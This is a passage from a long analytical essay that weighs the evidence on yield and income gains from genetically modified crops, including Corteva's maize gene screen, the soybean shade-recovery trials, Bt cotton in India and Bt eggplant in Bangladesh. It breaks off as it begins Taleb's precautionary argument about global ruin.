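Khaipho-Burch and colleagues draw their best evidence from the American seed company Corteva Agriscience, which spent nearly two decades adding genes to maize and growing the plants in fields. They report that Corteva tested 1,671 genes from 47 species. Only 22 did well enough in a first trial to deserve more work, and in later rounds only one, called *zmm28*, gave the kind of gain the company had hoped for. It raised yield by about 2 percent in trials of 48 hybrids over four years, in 58 combinations of place and year.

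Of the 1,671 genes on Corteva's list, 22 passed the first trial and only one held up. The base rate was therefore 1 in 1,671, and a gene that passed the first trial had a 1 in 22 chance of being the one that held up. Passing raised the odds from 1:1,670 to 1:21, which under Bayes' rule is a likelihood ratio of 1,670/21, or about 80. That is strong evidence, yet 21 of the 22 genes that passed later disappointed. Being 95 percent sure that a gene will hold up requires odds of 19:1, so a gene that has passed the first trial needs further evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 × 21, or about 400.

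The ratio of 80 assumes that the first trial missed no useful gene, but it probably missed some. Seed World, a trade magazine, reported in 2021 that some of Corteva's genes helped one hybrid but did nothing for another, or even harmed it. A useful gene could therefore look worthless if it was first tested in the wrong hybrid. If the first trial missed half of the useful genes, there were really two, so the base rate doubles to 2 in 1,671 and the ratio falls to about 40. But a gene that passed still has a 1 in 22 chance, because that figure comes from counting what happened afterwards, so it still needs the further 400. The assumption matters mainly to someone deciding whether to retest a rejected gene.

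A bigger uncertainty is what counts as success. *Successes and insights of an industry biotech program* (Simmons, Lafitte and colleagues, 2021), a review from inside the company, calls the 22 genes "validated" leads and puts the success rate at over 1 percent, or 1 in 76. Both accounts can be right if all 22 genes raised yields but only *zmm28* did so by enough, in enough hybrids, to be worth selling. Company researchers had a reason to prefer the looser definition of success, and critics of single-gene claims the stricter one.

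The choice between the two rates makes a large difference to a new claim from outside the program. The table assumes field trials as reliable as those in the earlier example of a promised 30 percent gain, so each success again has a likelihood ratio of 16.

| Independent successful trials | Starting from 1 in 1,671 | Starting from 1 in 76 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06% | 1.3% |
| One | 1% | 18% |
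| Two | 13% | 77% |
| Three | 71% | 98% |

One good trial leaves the claim probably false on either count, but three are enough to make it probably true on both.

Neither rate is for a gain of 10 percent or more. If the best of 1,671 genes added 2 percent, none of them added 10. The chance of such a gain may still be above zero, since a true rate of 1 in 560 would produce no successes in 1,671 attempts about one time in 20. A university team may have a good biological reason for choosing its gene, but Corteva's researchers also had reasons for their choices, and they had narrowed their list from thousands of candidates.

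### What happened to the gene that held up

Maize already has the *zmm28* gene but switches it on only after growing about six leaves. Wu, Lawit and colleagues (2019), in *Overexpression of zmm28 increases maize grain yield in the field*, added a copy that works earlier and more strongly. They tried 13 genetic switches for the copy and used the most consistent one to produce 52 lines of maize, each with the copy at a different place in the genome. Of these lines, 46 yielded more than unmodified plants. They retested the six best in more places and kept the two in which the inserted DNA was complete. Across 58 locations, those two yielded more than the unmodified plants 79 and 78 percent of the time.

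In Wu and colleagues' measurements, photosynthesis per unit of leaf rose by 8 or 9 percent and nitrogen uptake in plants grown in water rose by 16 to 18 percent, but the amount of grain rose by only about 2 percent. A plant has to turn extra sugar into extra seeds and then fill them, and something else can run short at each step. A paper that reports only the leaf measurement will make the gene's benefit look several times larger than the gain in grain.

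News reports gave a larger number. ISAAA's *Increase in Maize Yield Results from Overexpression of Single Gene* (2019) said that scientists had recorded 8 to 10 percent more yield, and an article excerpted by Genetic Literacy Project said "up to 10%". Corteva has since described a maize yield trait more carefully, though it still gave an "up to" figure. According to Feed & Grain's *Vylor unveils corn innovation roadmap*, the company's seed spin-off Vylor plans to sell a trait that added an average of three bushels an acre in field trials, and up to 10 in some cases. American farmers harvest roughly 180 bushels an acre, so the average gain is a little under 2 percent.

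EFSA's *Assessment of genetically modified maize DP202216 for food and feed uses*, published in 2024, covers trials in which one of the two *zmm28* maizes yielded less than the same hybrid without the added DNA. The applicant submitted these trials, which took place at 12 sites in the United States and Canada in 2017. The maize yielded 4 percent less, or 5 percent less when sprayed with the weedkiller it also tolerates. EFSA considered the sites typical and the weather unexceptional, and concluded that nobody can yet predict whether the yield gain will appear in a given set of trials. Results from one hybrid in one season do not cancel an average over 48 hybrids and four years, but they show how far individual results can be from that average.

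EFSA was assessing safety, so the lower yield didn't count against the application. Testbiotech, a German group critical of genetic engineering, lists the maize under the heading "higher yield potential" and says it has been approved for food and feed in the EU since 8 October 2024.

### How a gain of 2 percent turns into 12

Even honest researchers will overstate a gain if they report it because it was large. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the item's value.

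Suppose a gene adds 2 percent to a crop's yield, and the trial is so small that chance differences in soil and weather typically shift the result by 5 points either way. To pass the usual test of statistical significance, the measured gain has to be about 10 percent. Only about 6 in 100 such trials would measure a gain that large, and their average gain would be about 12 percent. Any significant gain that gets published is therefore at least about five times the true one. If the researchers grew the same seed again, they should expect a gain of 2 percent. The same selection exaggerates early reports of harm, since a small feeding trial that detects a real danger will usually overstate it.

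Much larger trials fix this problem. To detect a 2 percent gain four times out of five, the team would need about fifty times as many plots. Wu and colleagues used more than 2,400 replications. They also avoided the winner's curse at an earlier stage by using one set of results to pick their six best lines and another to measure them.

Selective reporting adds to the problem. Khaipho-Burch and colleagues say that some researchers grow many plots and publish only the yields from the best ones. Selection also happens between teams. If twenty laboratories each test a useless gene, and 5 percent of useless genes pass, on average one laboratory will have a publishable result, and readers will see only that one. Corteva's count is valuable mainly because the company also published how many genes it had tried.

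Other gains are real in the experiment but don't carry over to farms. Plants at the edge of a plot get more light and compete with fewer neighbours, and in a small plot a large share of the plants are at the edge. Many experimenters also space their plants much more widely than farmers do, and some measure single plants. A gene that makes a plant taller helps it take light from shorter neighbours, but this advantage can vanish in a farmer's field, where every plant carries the gene. This matters a great deal in maize, which farmers now sow three or four times as densely as they did a century ago.

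Trials can also overstate a benefit by using an old crop variety for comparison. Khaipho-Burch and colleagues say that old varieties can yield 4 to 17 times less than today's commercial ones. A gene that fixes a weakness in an old variety may add nothing to a modern one without that weakness.

Reviewers could catch most of these faults, but journals often choose reviewers who know molecular biology and have never run a yield trial. A typical paper in *Nature* or *Science* explains at length how a gene works and covers the harvest in a few sentences. The thirteen scientists blame this kind of reviewing, and research teams without breeders or agronomists, more than dishonesty.

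### Five criteria

Khaipho-Burch and colleagues ask researchers, reviewers and editors to apply five criteria before anyone claims that a gene raises yield. Each criterion removes some of the causes above.

| Criterion | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Measure yield in the standard way, as dry grain or root matter per unit of area | Gains in grain length or width that never reach the harvest |
| Repeat trials across plots, places and years | Most of the luck behind the winner's curse, and results from the best plots only |
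| Use the varieties, planting densities and methods that farmers use | Edge effects, wide spacing and outdated varieties |
| Use proper controls, including plants with all the added DNA except the key gene | Weak comparison varieties, and side effects of the gene transfer |
| Prefer genes that breeders may have missed | Claims that were improbable from the start |

*A six-suggestion guide to building community*, a checklist based on the commentary, includes a useful question for the last criterion. If some commercial varieties already have a gene, why haven't breeders spread it to the rest?

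A written list also helps with the reviewers, because an editor can check whether a paper reports more than one season without knowing agronomy. None of the criteria accounts for the nineteen laboratories that found nothing. Medical researchers address that problem by registering trials before they start. The commentary mentions clinical registries as a model for consistent testing standards, but not for announcing trials in advance.

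*So are soybeans sorted or not?*, on agro.biodiver.se, reports that when Khaipho-Burch first complained, some people answered that such trials cost too much to be a condition of publication. That is a fair objection, but a team that can't afford trials can still publish its molecular findings and leave out the claim about yield. Public networks can also share the cost. One such network, the American Genomes to Fields Initiative, tests maize varieties at 30 locations every year.

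Regulators also bear some responsibility. The commentary concedes that strict rules on growing genetically modified plants, and the expense of following them, may partly explain why trials are small. The rules exist because of suspected harm, but they also slow the collection of evidence about benefits. A ministry that doubts a promised yield and makes field trials hard to run will keep doubting it even if the promise is true.

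### What breeders have already found

Even without Corteva's count, the history of crop breeding gives reason to expect few large gains from single genes. Farmers and breeders have selected crops for yield for thousands of years, and very intensely over the past century. Breeders would have noticed a gene variant that greatly raised yields in most fields and put it into their varieties long ago. The remaining variants are very numerous, and most have tiny effects. Khaipho-Burch and colleagues conclude that, apart from genes that help against pests, disease and harsh conditions, at most a handful have major benefits for yield.

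The argument applies only to traits that selection could have produced. Maize had no gene for a bacterial insecticide, so breeders could not select for one. Insect-resistant maize does give a large gain, yielding about 10 percent more than nearly identical maize without the genes in the field studies pooled by *Impact of genetically engineered maize on agronomic, environmental and toxicological traits*. The gain comes from protecting a harvest that insects would have eaten.

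Changes in farming can also make an old variant valuable. In the Green Revolution of the mid-twentieth century, breeders developed wheat and rice with gene variants that made the plants shorter and less likely to blow over. A short plant loses the competition for light in the wild, but it produces far more grain in a field of equally short plants with plenty of synthetic fertiliser.

Corteva's gene is a subtler exception. Maize growers had already selected for *zmm28* during domestication, and Wu and colleagues infer that this selection had used up the gene's natural variation. The added copy is active at a stage of growth when the natural gene is not, so it gave breeders a new variation to select, but the gain was still only about 2 percent.

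The drought-proof wheat from earlier sections falls somewhere in between. Dry years have always happened, so breeders have always been able to select for yield in them. If the desert grass is related closely enough to cross with wheat, they could have used its gene too, and its absence from their varieties counts somewhat against it. If the grass is too distant to cross, that absence is little reason for doubt. Under the new European law, the gene can qualify for exemption from the GM rules only if the grass is closely related. This argument therefore gives most reason to doubt spectacular yields from the exempt plants, although gene editing can still save breeders years of crossing.

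### Soybeans that adjust faster to shade

The study behind the 2022 headlines was about photosynthesis. In full sun a leaf absorbs more light than it can use and sheds the excess as heat, which protects it from damage. When a cloud or another leaf shades it, the leaf keeps shedding energy for some minutes, wasting light it could now use. By one calculation, this reduces a soybean crop's daily carbon uptake by more than 11 percent.

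De Souza, Burgess and colleagues (2022), in *Soybean photosynthesis and crop yield are improved by accelerating recovery from photoprotection*, gave soybeans three genes from thale cress that speed up this recovery. They had reason to expect a gain, because the same change had increased tobacco growth by 14 to 21 percent in field trials. In 2020 they grew eight modified lines in 15 blocks at Urbana, Illinois. Five of the eight yielded significantly more seed than unmodified plants, with an average gain of 24.5 percent across the five and 33 percent in the best line. In 2021 the modified plants did not yield significantly more than unmodified ones.

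The 24.5 percent figure averages only the five lines that did well. If the other three gained nothing, the average across all eight was about 15 percent, and counting 2021 as another zero brings it below 8. The 2020 gain is suspiciously large for its supposed cause. Photosynthetic efficiency in changing light rose by between 1 and 10 percent, and the 11 percent loss that the genes were meant to reduce is less than half the reported increase in seed. The article's abstract gives the 33 percent but leaves out the failure in 2021, though the text reports it.

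De Souza and colleagues offer two explanations for 2021. A severe storm flattened the crop just before the seeds filled, leaving many leaves in permanent shade, and there were 20 percent fewer of the switches between sun and shade that the modified plants benefit from. The drop in switches alone should have left most of the benefit, so the storm has to explain most of the loss. It may well do so, since the modified plants had 13 percent more pods at harvest. But storms also flatten crops on farms, so the benefit is worth less if it depends on the crop staying upright.

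Sinclair, Specht and colleagues (2023), in *Comment on Soybean photosynthesis and crop yield are improved*, argued that there was little basis for expecting the change to raise yields and that the field experiment was flawed. De Souza, Burgess and colleagues (2023), in *Response to Comments on Soybean photosynthesis and crop yield is improved*, replied that their critics were wrong to think that better photosynthesis can't raise yields and to accept only one experimental design. Their first point is persuasive, since soybeans grown in air with extra carbon dioxide do produce more seed. Many experimental designs can be valid, but one location with one good season out of two can't support a general claim about yield. Steven Burgess, one of the soybean team, accepted on Twitter that the criticism was valid and, as agro.biodiver.se reports, called the paper a proof of principle.

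More field results appeared in May 2026. In nearby Champaign, Singh, De Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Combined Effects of Elevated [CO2] and Accelerated NPQ Relaxation*, grew the line that had shown the 33 percent gain, both in ordinary air and in air with extra carbon dioxide. In both, it yielded no more seed than unmodified soybeans. The modified plants used light more efficiently while young but did not take in more carbon. They made more seeds, but the seeds were about 8 percent smaller. Extra carbon dioxide raised seed weight per plant by at least half in both kinds of soybean, so the plants could have filled more seed if they had made more sugar. This evidence is weaker than it looks from the publication date, because the team grew the crop in 2021, the same bad season, and in only four blocks, too few to rule out a modest gain.

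Singh and colleagues also list attempts in other species. The same approach reduced growth or yield in thale cress, potato and creeping bentgrass, but improved the yield of the grass *Setaria* under some conditions.

A rough estimate for the claim can start from the more generous base rate in Corteva's screen, 1 in 76. Five successes out of eight are hard to attribute to luck with individual plants, but the five lines shared one field, one season and one set of unmodified plants, so a likelihood ratio of 50 for the 2020 result seems generous enough. That raises the probability of a worthwhile gain to 40 percent. If a trial misses a real gain 20 percent of the time and correctly finds nothing 95 percent of the time when there is no gain, the failure in 2021 has a likelihood ratio of 20/95, or 0.21, and lowers the probability to 12 percent. If the storm entirely explains that failure, the probability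 stays at 40 percent.

These figures are the chances of a worthwhile gain of any size, and the chance of a lasting 24.5 percent gain is much lower. A research funder could reasonably pay for several more seasons of trials in several places on a 12 percent chance, since the cost is small and a modest gain in so large a crop would be valuable. A government planning its food supply around the headline gain would need a chance closer to 95 percent, which Corteva took years of trials to approach.

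## What genetically modified crops promised and what was measured

Soybeans that adjust faster to shade are still experimental. Nearly all the GM crops that farmers grow rely on two older traits, insect resistance (Bt) and weedkiller tolerance, which do little for a plant with no insects or weeds around it. Supporters of GM crops promised much more than these two traits provide.

In 1989 the Kenyan scholar Calestous Juma wrote that biotechnology, unlike earlier technological revolutions, suited decentralised production. In 2000 Norman Borlaug, often called the father of the Green Revolution, argued that the world needed genetic modification to feed its growing population. *Beyond the Genome* (Rock, Schnurr and colleagues, 2023) collects these and similar statements about what the technology would do for African farmers. Monsanto projected that its Bt cotton would raise yields in India by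 50 percent, according to *Farmer-suicide in India*. Companies and scientists also predicted less spraying, higher incomes for smallholders, and drought-tolerant crops.

### Higher yields

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) is the best-known summary of the evidence. It pools 147 studies of GM soybean, maize and cotton and expresses each result as the percentage difference between GM and non-GM fields. The table gives the averages, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

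| | All GM crops | Insect-resistant | Weedkiller-tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | +22% (16 to 27) | +25% (18 to 31) | +9% (2 to 17) |
| Pesticide quantity | −37% (−48 to −26) | −42% (−52 to −31) | +2% (−20 to +25) |
| Pesticide cost | −39% (−47 to −31) | −43% (−52 to −35) | −25% (−34 to −17) |
| Farmer's profit | +68% (46 to 90) | +69% (46 to 91) | +64% (−25 to +153) |

The 22 percent is an average over studies, so it is weak evidence about the average hectare. Of the 451 yield comparisons, 353 concern insect resistance, but weedkiller tolerance is the more common trait on farms. It was present in 92 percent of the GM crops that farmers harvested in 2024, according to Brookes's *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024* (2026).

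Klümper and Qaim also estimated how much each feature of a study changed its result. Yield gains were 14 percentage points higher in developing countries than in rich ones, and 12 points higher in peer-reviewed journals than elsewhere. Their equation predicts no yield gain for a simple farm survey of a weedkiller-tolerant crop in a rich country, published outside a journal. It predicts a gain of about 33 percent for a similar survey of a Bt crop in a developing country, published in a journal.

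They blame the gap between journal studies and other work mainly on reports by campaign groups, some of which fell short of scientific standards. That may explain part of it, but the same gap would appear if journals preferred to publish large effects. They also say publication bias couldn't distort their average because they included work from outside the journals, but they couldn't include disappointing trials that researchers never wrote up. Industry funding made little difference to the results, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that it inflated them by 10 points.

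Most of the variation between places has a simple cause. Suppose insects eat a share d of the harvest in spite of the farmer's spraying. Protecting the crop completely then raises the yield by

d / (1 − d).

If insects destroy 5 percent of a crop, stopping them raises the yield by about 5 percent. If they destroy 20 percent, the gain is 25 percent, and if they destroy a third, it is 50 percent. Monsanto's projection was therefore possible only on a farm that was losing a third of its cotton. Brookes puts the average yield gain from Bt cotton since 1996 at 13.9 percent, and at zero in Australia, where growers had already controlled bollworms (caterpillars that eat the cotton bolls) by heavy spraying. Australian farmers still used much less insecticide.

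*Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a review by a National Academies expert committee for American policymakers, found no "significant signature" of the technology in how fast US yields of maize, cotton and soybean were rising, where gains of this size might be expected to show up. ITIF's *U.S. National Academy of Science Reaffirms Safety of GMOs for 11th Time* (2016), from a think tank that favours GM crops, called the committee's treatment of yields clumsy and confusing. An article excerpted by Genetic Literacy Project objected that several things affect yields at once, so national trends can hide the contribution of any one of them.

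A rough calculation supports the objection. If GM seed added 10 percent to a national yield over 20 years, it would raise yield growth by about half a percentage point a year. If weather typically pushes the yield 8 percent above or below its trend, a comparison of growth rates in the 20 years before and after would have a typical error of about 0.4 points, nearly as large as the effect. A 10 percent gain could therefore easily go unnoticed, but a 30 percent gain probably could not, so the committee's finding does count against claims that GM seed revolutionized American yields.

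Hansen and Wingender (2023), in *National and Global Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops*, compared yields across many countries before and after GM seed became available, between crops with and without GM versions, and between countries that did and did not grow GM crops. This cancels out influences that affect every crop in a country, such as weather or a better fertiliser supply. They found higher yields with GM crops, especially in poor countries, and estimated that without them the world would have needed 3.4 percent more cropland to match its 2019 output.

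On 1.4 billion hectares of arable land, that is about 48 million hectares. Brookes, a consultant, adds up published farm studies crop by crop and gets 25.5 million for 2024. Hansen and Wingender's figure may be too high if the countries that allowed GM crops were also investing more in those crops, as Brazil and Argentina did with soybeans. Both methods find a real gain, which came mostly from insect-resistant crops and hardly at all from plants that yield more when nothing is attacking them.

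### Higher incomes for poor farmers

India approved Bt cotton in 2002, and within a decade farmers planted it on 90 percent of the country's cotton land. Most of them were smallholders, which made India the main test of whether GM seed helps the poor. *Biotechnology and Solutions*, a review of Bt cotton, reports that early field trials produced 40 percent more cotton with half the insecticide.

In *Economic Impacts and Impact Dynamics of Bt (Bacillus thuringiensis) Cotton in India*, Kathage and Qaim (2012) surveyed 533 farm households in four states between 2002 and 2008. They estimated that Bt cotton raised yields by 24 percent, profits by 50 percent and household living standards by 18 percent, and saw no sign of the benefits fading. Because they surveyed the same households repeatedly, they could control for lasting differences in farming skill, which would otherwise inflate the estimates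 when better farmers adopt the seed first.

Profit rises by a much larger percentage than yield because it is what remains after costs. Suppose a farmer sells cotton for 100 and spends 70 on growing it, which leaves 30. If she harvests 22 percent more and her costs rise by 3 percent, the averages in the meta-analysis, she earns 122, spends 72 and keeps 50, a gain of two-thirds. If her yield rises by only 2 percent and her costs still rise by 3 percent, she keeps 30, the same as before.

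In *Long-term impacts of Bt cotton in India* (2020), K.R. Kranthi, a former director of India's Central Institute for Cotton Research, and the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone compared 20 years of national and state records with the spread of Bt seed. Cotton yields jumped in 2003, but Stone notes in WashU's *Long-term analysis shows GM cotton no match for insects in India* (2020) that Bt made up less than 5 percent of the crop that year. Farmers were also using more fertiliser and new insecticides at the time. Stone adds in *A Long-term Analysis of a Controversial GMO Crop* that yields rose only slightly when Bt seed spread, from 2005 to 2007, and had not improved in the 13 years before he wrote.

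Kranthi and Stone are right about the jump, because even if Bt cotton yielded 24 percent more, planting it on 5 percent of the land would raise the national yield by about 1 percent. Their argument about the following years is weaker. According to *Biotechnology and Solutions*, the Bt area grew from 0.56 million hectares in 2004/5 to 3.7 million in 2006/7, out of roughly 9 million hectares of cotton. If Kathage and Qaim's 24 percent is correct, that expansion should have added about 8 percent to the national yield, which would be hard to distinguish from a slight rise.

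According to ISAAA's *Bt Cotton Adoption in India Impacts Yields, Profits, and Living Standards* (2020), Qaim made the related objection that Kranthi and Stone had re-examined the years up to 2008 with cruder data than the farm surveys, though he praised their attempt to study long-term effects. Mayee, Choudhary and Suresh called Kranthi and Stone's conclusions biased and warned that they could derail technological development, but that risk has no bearing on whether the conclusions are true.

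The 24 percent may be somewhat high. *Yield and Economic Performance of Organic and Conventional Cotton-Based Farming Systems* reports a field trial in India in which Bt cotton yielded 14 to 16 percent more than ordinary cotton on the same soil. It suggests that the ordinary seed in the farm survey was poor because suppliers were abandoning it. Farmers may also have taken better care of their expensive new seed. Economists call the resulting distortion cultivation bias, and comparing a household with itself doesn't remove it.

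The years after 2008 look worse for Bt cotton. Subramanian (2023), in *Sustainable agriculture and GM crops*, surveyed 320 households in the Ballari district of Karnataka four times between 2012 and 2017. Yields fell from 976 kilograms an acre in 2013/14 to 380 in 2015/16, when farmers facing a severe attack of pink bollworm gave up spraying. Over the whole period, he found no effect of Bt cotton on profits. But every cotton plot in the sample was Bt by then, so he measured the effect of giving more land to Bt cotton instead of other crops. He could not compare it with ordinary cotton, which might have done even worse.

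These studies mostly measured different things in different years, so their findings can all be true. Early adopters' farms could have gained roughly 15 to 25 percent even if the national yield rose mainly because of fertiliser and new insecticides, and even if the benefit shrank once the bollworms adapted. In *Is Bt Cotton a Pro-Poor Technology?* (2010), published when the results still looked good, Glover called claims of success for poor farmers selective, incomplete and premature, and the last of these criticisms has held up well.

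Estimates of the worldwide benefit are much more favorable. Brookes estimates that GM crops added $384.9 billion to farm income between 1996 and 2024, or $106 a hectare, with 52 percent going to developing countries. Where he has no measurements, he extends earlier ones, and the Indian cotton surveys he cites in explaining the method date from 2004 to 2007. He acknowledges that this could overstate the benefit. He also values the extra harvest at the prices farmers actually received, so his estimate doesn't show what they would have earned if, without GM crops, a smaller world harvest had kept prices higher. Han (2026), in *GM Crops and Trade Policies*, models such wider effects on spending and trade.

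### A trial in 200 villages

A randomised trial avoids most of the problems with the Indian evidence because the seed is assigned at random. In 2013 Bangladesh approved four varieties of Bt eggplant that a public institute had bred to resist the fruit and shoot borer, a caterpillar that some farmers spray against more than a hundred times a season. *Economic and Health Impacts of Genetically Modified Eggplant* (Ahmed, Hoddinott and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial in which a survey firm randomly assigned 100 villages to grow Bt eggplant and 100 to grow an ordinary variety. In the winter of 2017/18, nearly 1,200 farmers each planted a plot of 0.04 hectares. Both groups received seedlings, fertiliser and training.

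The borer infested 1.8 percent of Bt plants and 33.9 percent of non-Bt plants. In their final results, published in *The Impacts of GM Foods*, Ahmed, Hoddinott and colleagues (2021) found that Bt farmers harvested 51 percent more, spent 37.5 percent less on pesticides and earned 128 percent more after costs. Bt farmers who already had chronic breathing or skin problems were 11.5 percentage points less likely to report symptoms of pesticide poisoning.

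The effect on the borer is beyond reasonable doubt, but the yield gain may be inflated. By the formula above, a 51 percent gain means pests were destroying a third of the ordinary crop, so nearly every infested plant would have had to lose all its fruit. The ordinary plots also produced only about 7 tonnes a hectare, though the same farmers had reported nearly 34 tonnes the previous season. They may have overestimated that earlier harvest, or the variety they were given may have done badly in the trial. Bt farmers also reported fewer beetles, whiteflies and mites, which the Bt protein isn't meant to control, although they sprayed less. These farmers knew which seed they had, and may have tended the crop better or judged it more favourably.

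The trial covered one season in districts chosen because they had many eggplant growers, so it can't show how long the protection lasts. IASVN's *Survey Examines Farmers’ Adoption of Bt Brinjal in Bangladesh* (2025) reports that 64 percent of 308 farmers were willing to grow the crop, but only 43 percent did. Even so, for a poor farmer with a bad borer problem, the trial is the strongest evidence that a GM crop delivered what its developers promised.

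### Less pesticide, until the pests adapt

Insect-resistant crops reduced spraying, as promised, at least at first. Brookes reports that cotton growers in countries such as China used to spray 15 to 20 times a year against bollworms and now typically spray fewer than five times, mostly against other insects. The plant geneticist Pamela Ronald, a defender of the technology, writes in *The Truth About GMOs* (2013) that less spraying in China allowed more beneficial insects to survive.

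For weedkiller-tolerant crops, by contrast, Klümper and Qaim found no reduction in the quantity of pesticide used, so any promise that these crops would cut chemical use was wrong. Farmers did spend less on pesticide, because glyphosate was cheaper than the products it replaced. They also ploughed less. Ronald cites reductions of 25 to 58 percent in the number of tillage operations on soybean farms in Argentina and the United States.

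In 1997 Monsanto scientists argued that weeds were unlikely to evolve resistance to glyphosate. Ronald counted 24 resistant weed species in 2013, and Brookes counts 62 as of May 2026. Brookes argues that GM crops have not sped up weed resistance overall, noting that 176 species resist another group of weedkillers, which farmers commonly use on conventional soybeans. But he accepts that relying on glyphosate alone helped resistant weeds spread, and that weed control on GM farms has generally cost more in the last ten years than in the early 2000s. Seed companies have responded with crops that tolerate two or three weedkillers.

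Insects can adapt just as weeds do, but farmers can slow them down by planting a strip of ordinary plants, called a refuge, beside the Bt crop. If one gene copy in a thousand makes a bollworm resistant, and a caterpillar needs two copies to survive on Bt cotton, only one caterpillar in a million survives. When a refuge keeps thousands of ordinary moths alive, that survivor will almost certainly mate with one of them, and their young, with one copy each, will die on the Bt cotton. Without a refuge, survivors mate with each other and their young inherit both copies.

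Ronald reports that pink bollworm resistance did not increase in Arizona, where growers planted enough refuges, but that too few refuges appear to have sped up resistance in India. Pink bollworms in India now survive both the first Bt cotton and its two-protein successor. Stone writes that aphids and other sap-sucking insects, which Bt doesn't kill, also multiplied as farmers used more fertiliser, and that Indian growers spend far more on insecticide than they did before Bt cotton. Kranthi and Stone write that Bt still controls another major cotton pest.

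The National Academies committee found no conclusive evidence that GM crops had caused environmental problems, but it called evolved resistance a major agricultural problem. Resistance mainly takes away the crops' benefit rather than adding a new danger, so farmers end up roughly where they were but paying more for seed.

### Drought tolerance and the crops that never came

American farmers have grown drought-tolerant GM maize since 2014. Brookes estimates, from Monsanto's own field trials, that it yields about 2.6 percent more than drought-tolerant maize from ordinary breeding. The GM maize covered 1 million hectares in 2024, about half a percent of the world's GM area. This is a modest gain in dry places, far short of the drought-proof crops that were promised. ISAAA reported in 2020 that Argentina had become the first country to approve a drought-tolerant GM wheat, but Brookes attributes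 no farm income to it.

Insect-resistance genes may have helped harvests in bad weather more than drought-tolerance genes have. *How Genetically Engineered Crops Influence U.S. Crop Yields*, a 2026 conference paper, concludes that GM crops have reduced the climate risk to American farming. Part of the reason may be that plants can reach more water when insects haven't chewed their roots.

In 2013 Ronald wrote that farmers were growing 30 GM crops and would have more than 120 by 2015, half of them from institutions in Asia and Latin America. She listed drought tolerance, better use of nitrogen, disease-resistant cassava, and vitamin-enriched Golden Rice among the traits on the way. By 2024, insect resistance and weedkiller tolerance still accounted for 99.8 percent of the farm income that Brookes attributes to GM crops since 1996. Drought-tolerant maize and virus-resistant papaya and squash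 made up the rest. Virus-resistant papaya works, and Ronald reports that about 70 percent of Hawaiian growers use it, but it covers very little land.

### African smallholders

Bill Gates, whose foundation has spent more than $170 million on GM crops, said in 2015 that genetic modification promised to solve African farmers' problems with nutrition, productivity and crop disease. Rock and colleagues cite figures from 2019 that put Africa's share of the world's GM crop area at less than 2 percent, or 0.3 percent excluding South Africa.

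There are two main explanations for why GM crops have delivered less than promised. Hansen and Wingender emphasize bans, which they estimate have limited the worldwide gain from GM crops to a third of its potential, with poor countries losing most. Rock and colleagues emphasize the seeds and the way donors developed them. The seeds often needed costly inputs and strict management, patents kept poor farmers from getting them, and African farmers and scientists had little say in what breeders worked on.

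Bans explain part of the record. But Burkina Faso allowed Bt cotton from 2008, and its cotton companies began to abandon it in 2016. The shorter fibres fetched a lower price, so larger harvests had not earned the companies more money. Hansen and Wingender's estimate of the potential gain assumes that seeds would do about as well in countries with bans as in similar countries without them, which is doubtful for crops and farming systems that breeders have neglected. The promise to African smallholders has mostly failed so far, but that is weak evidence about how a well-adapted seed would do.

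Rock and colleagues point out that supporters now describe gene editing as precise, cheap and fast, much as they once described genetic modification. The claim of precision is better supported this time. The record of genetically modified crops is more relevant to the claim that poor farmers will benefit, because a more accurate tool doesn't change who pays for the seeds or chooses the crops.

### A sceptic in 1996

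When commercial planting took off in 1996, a careful sceptic would have been right to expect insects to evolve resistance to the crops. Insects had become resistant to one insecticide after another, and the diamondback moth had already evolved resistance to Bt sprays on vegetable farms. Doubt about the headline numbers would also have been justified. Monsanto projected a 50 percent yield gain for Indian cotton, but the gain was 24 percent in the most favourable careful survey, about 15 percent in a controlled trial, and perhaps nothing by 2015. The sceptic would also have been right to doubt the promises of drought tolerance and a quick flow of new crops for poor countries.

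Her most likely mistake would have been to doubt that a single gene could raise harvests by 10 percent or more. That doubt is reasonable for genes meant to make plants grow faster, but the gain from insect resistance depended on how much the insects were eating, which she could have looked up. She might also have expected an expensive industrial seed to help only rich farmers, yet the yield gains were largest in developing countries, where pests did the most damage.

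Someone who looked only at yields would also have underestimated the appeal of weedkiller tolerance. American farmers planted weedkiller-tolerant soybeans on nearly all their soybean land, even though yields rose little or not at all, because the trait made weeding cheaper and saved them time. Asking farmers what they disliked about growing soybeans could have predicted this.

The sceptic would have done best with a separate, dated estimate for each trait and region. An Indian farmer who relied in 2015 on profits measured before 2008 would have lost money that year.

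## The argument that genetically modified crops risk global ruin

None of these yields and incomes would matter if GM crops could destroy the world's food supply. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that they could, and that even a tiny chance of it justifies severe limits. Nassim Nicholas Taleb is a former options trader who writes about rare, extreme events, and Rupert Read is a philosopher. Their co-authors Raphael Douady, Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam work on mathematics and complex systems. Their argument has five steps:

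1. Some harms spread through a whole system and leave it unable to recover. The authors call this ruin.
2. If people keep taking a small chance of ruin, it becomes almost certain.
3. The cost of ruin is effectively infinite, so no benefit can outweigh a real chance of it.
4. GM crops carry such a chance.
5. Nobody should therefore release them without near-certainty that they are safe, and whoever proposes the release must supply the evidence.

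The term "ruin" comes from the mathematics of gambling and insurance. A gambler who loses half his money can win it back, but one who loses all of it has nothing left to bet. For a species, ruin is extinction, and for the planet it is what the authors call ecocide, an irreversible end to life on some scale.

The argument measures harm by multiplying the amount of destruction by how long it lasts. A forest that burns down and regrows in 80 years counts as 80 years of lost forest, while a permanent loss counts as infinite. Any probability of permanent loss above zero then makes the expected harm infinite, so it outweighs any benefit, because benefits are finite.

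The argument therefore makes promised benefits irrelevant, even when they are real, so people can accept it without doubting any promise about yields. Even if Anna, the farmer, became certain that the drought-proof wheat works, she would still have to refuse it. The Bangladeshi farmers in the Bt eggplant trial would have to give up their gains.

### The arithmetic of repeated risk

If each exposure to a danger has a probability p of causing ruin, the chance of ruin within n exposures is

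1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

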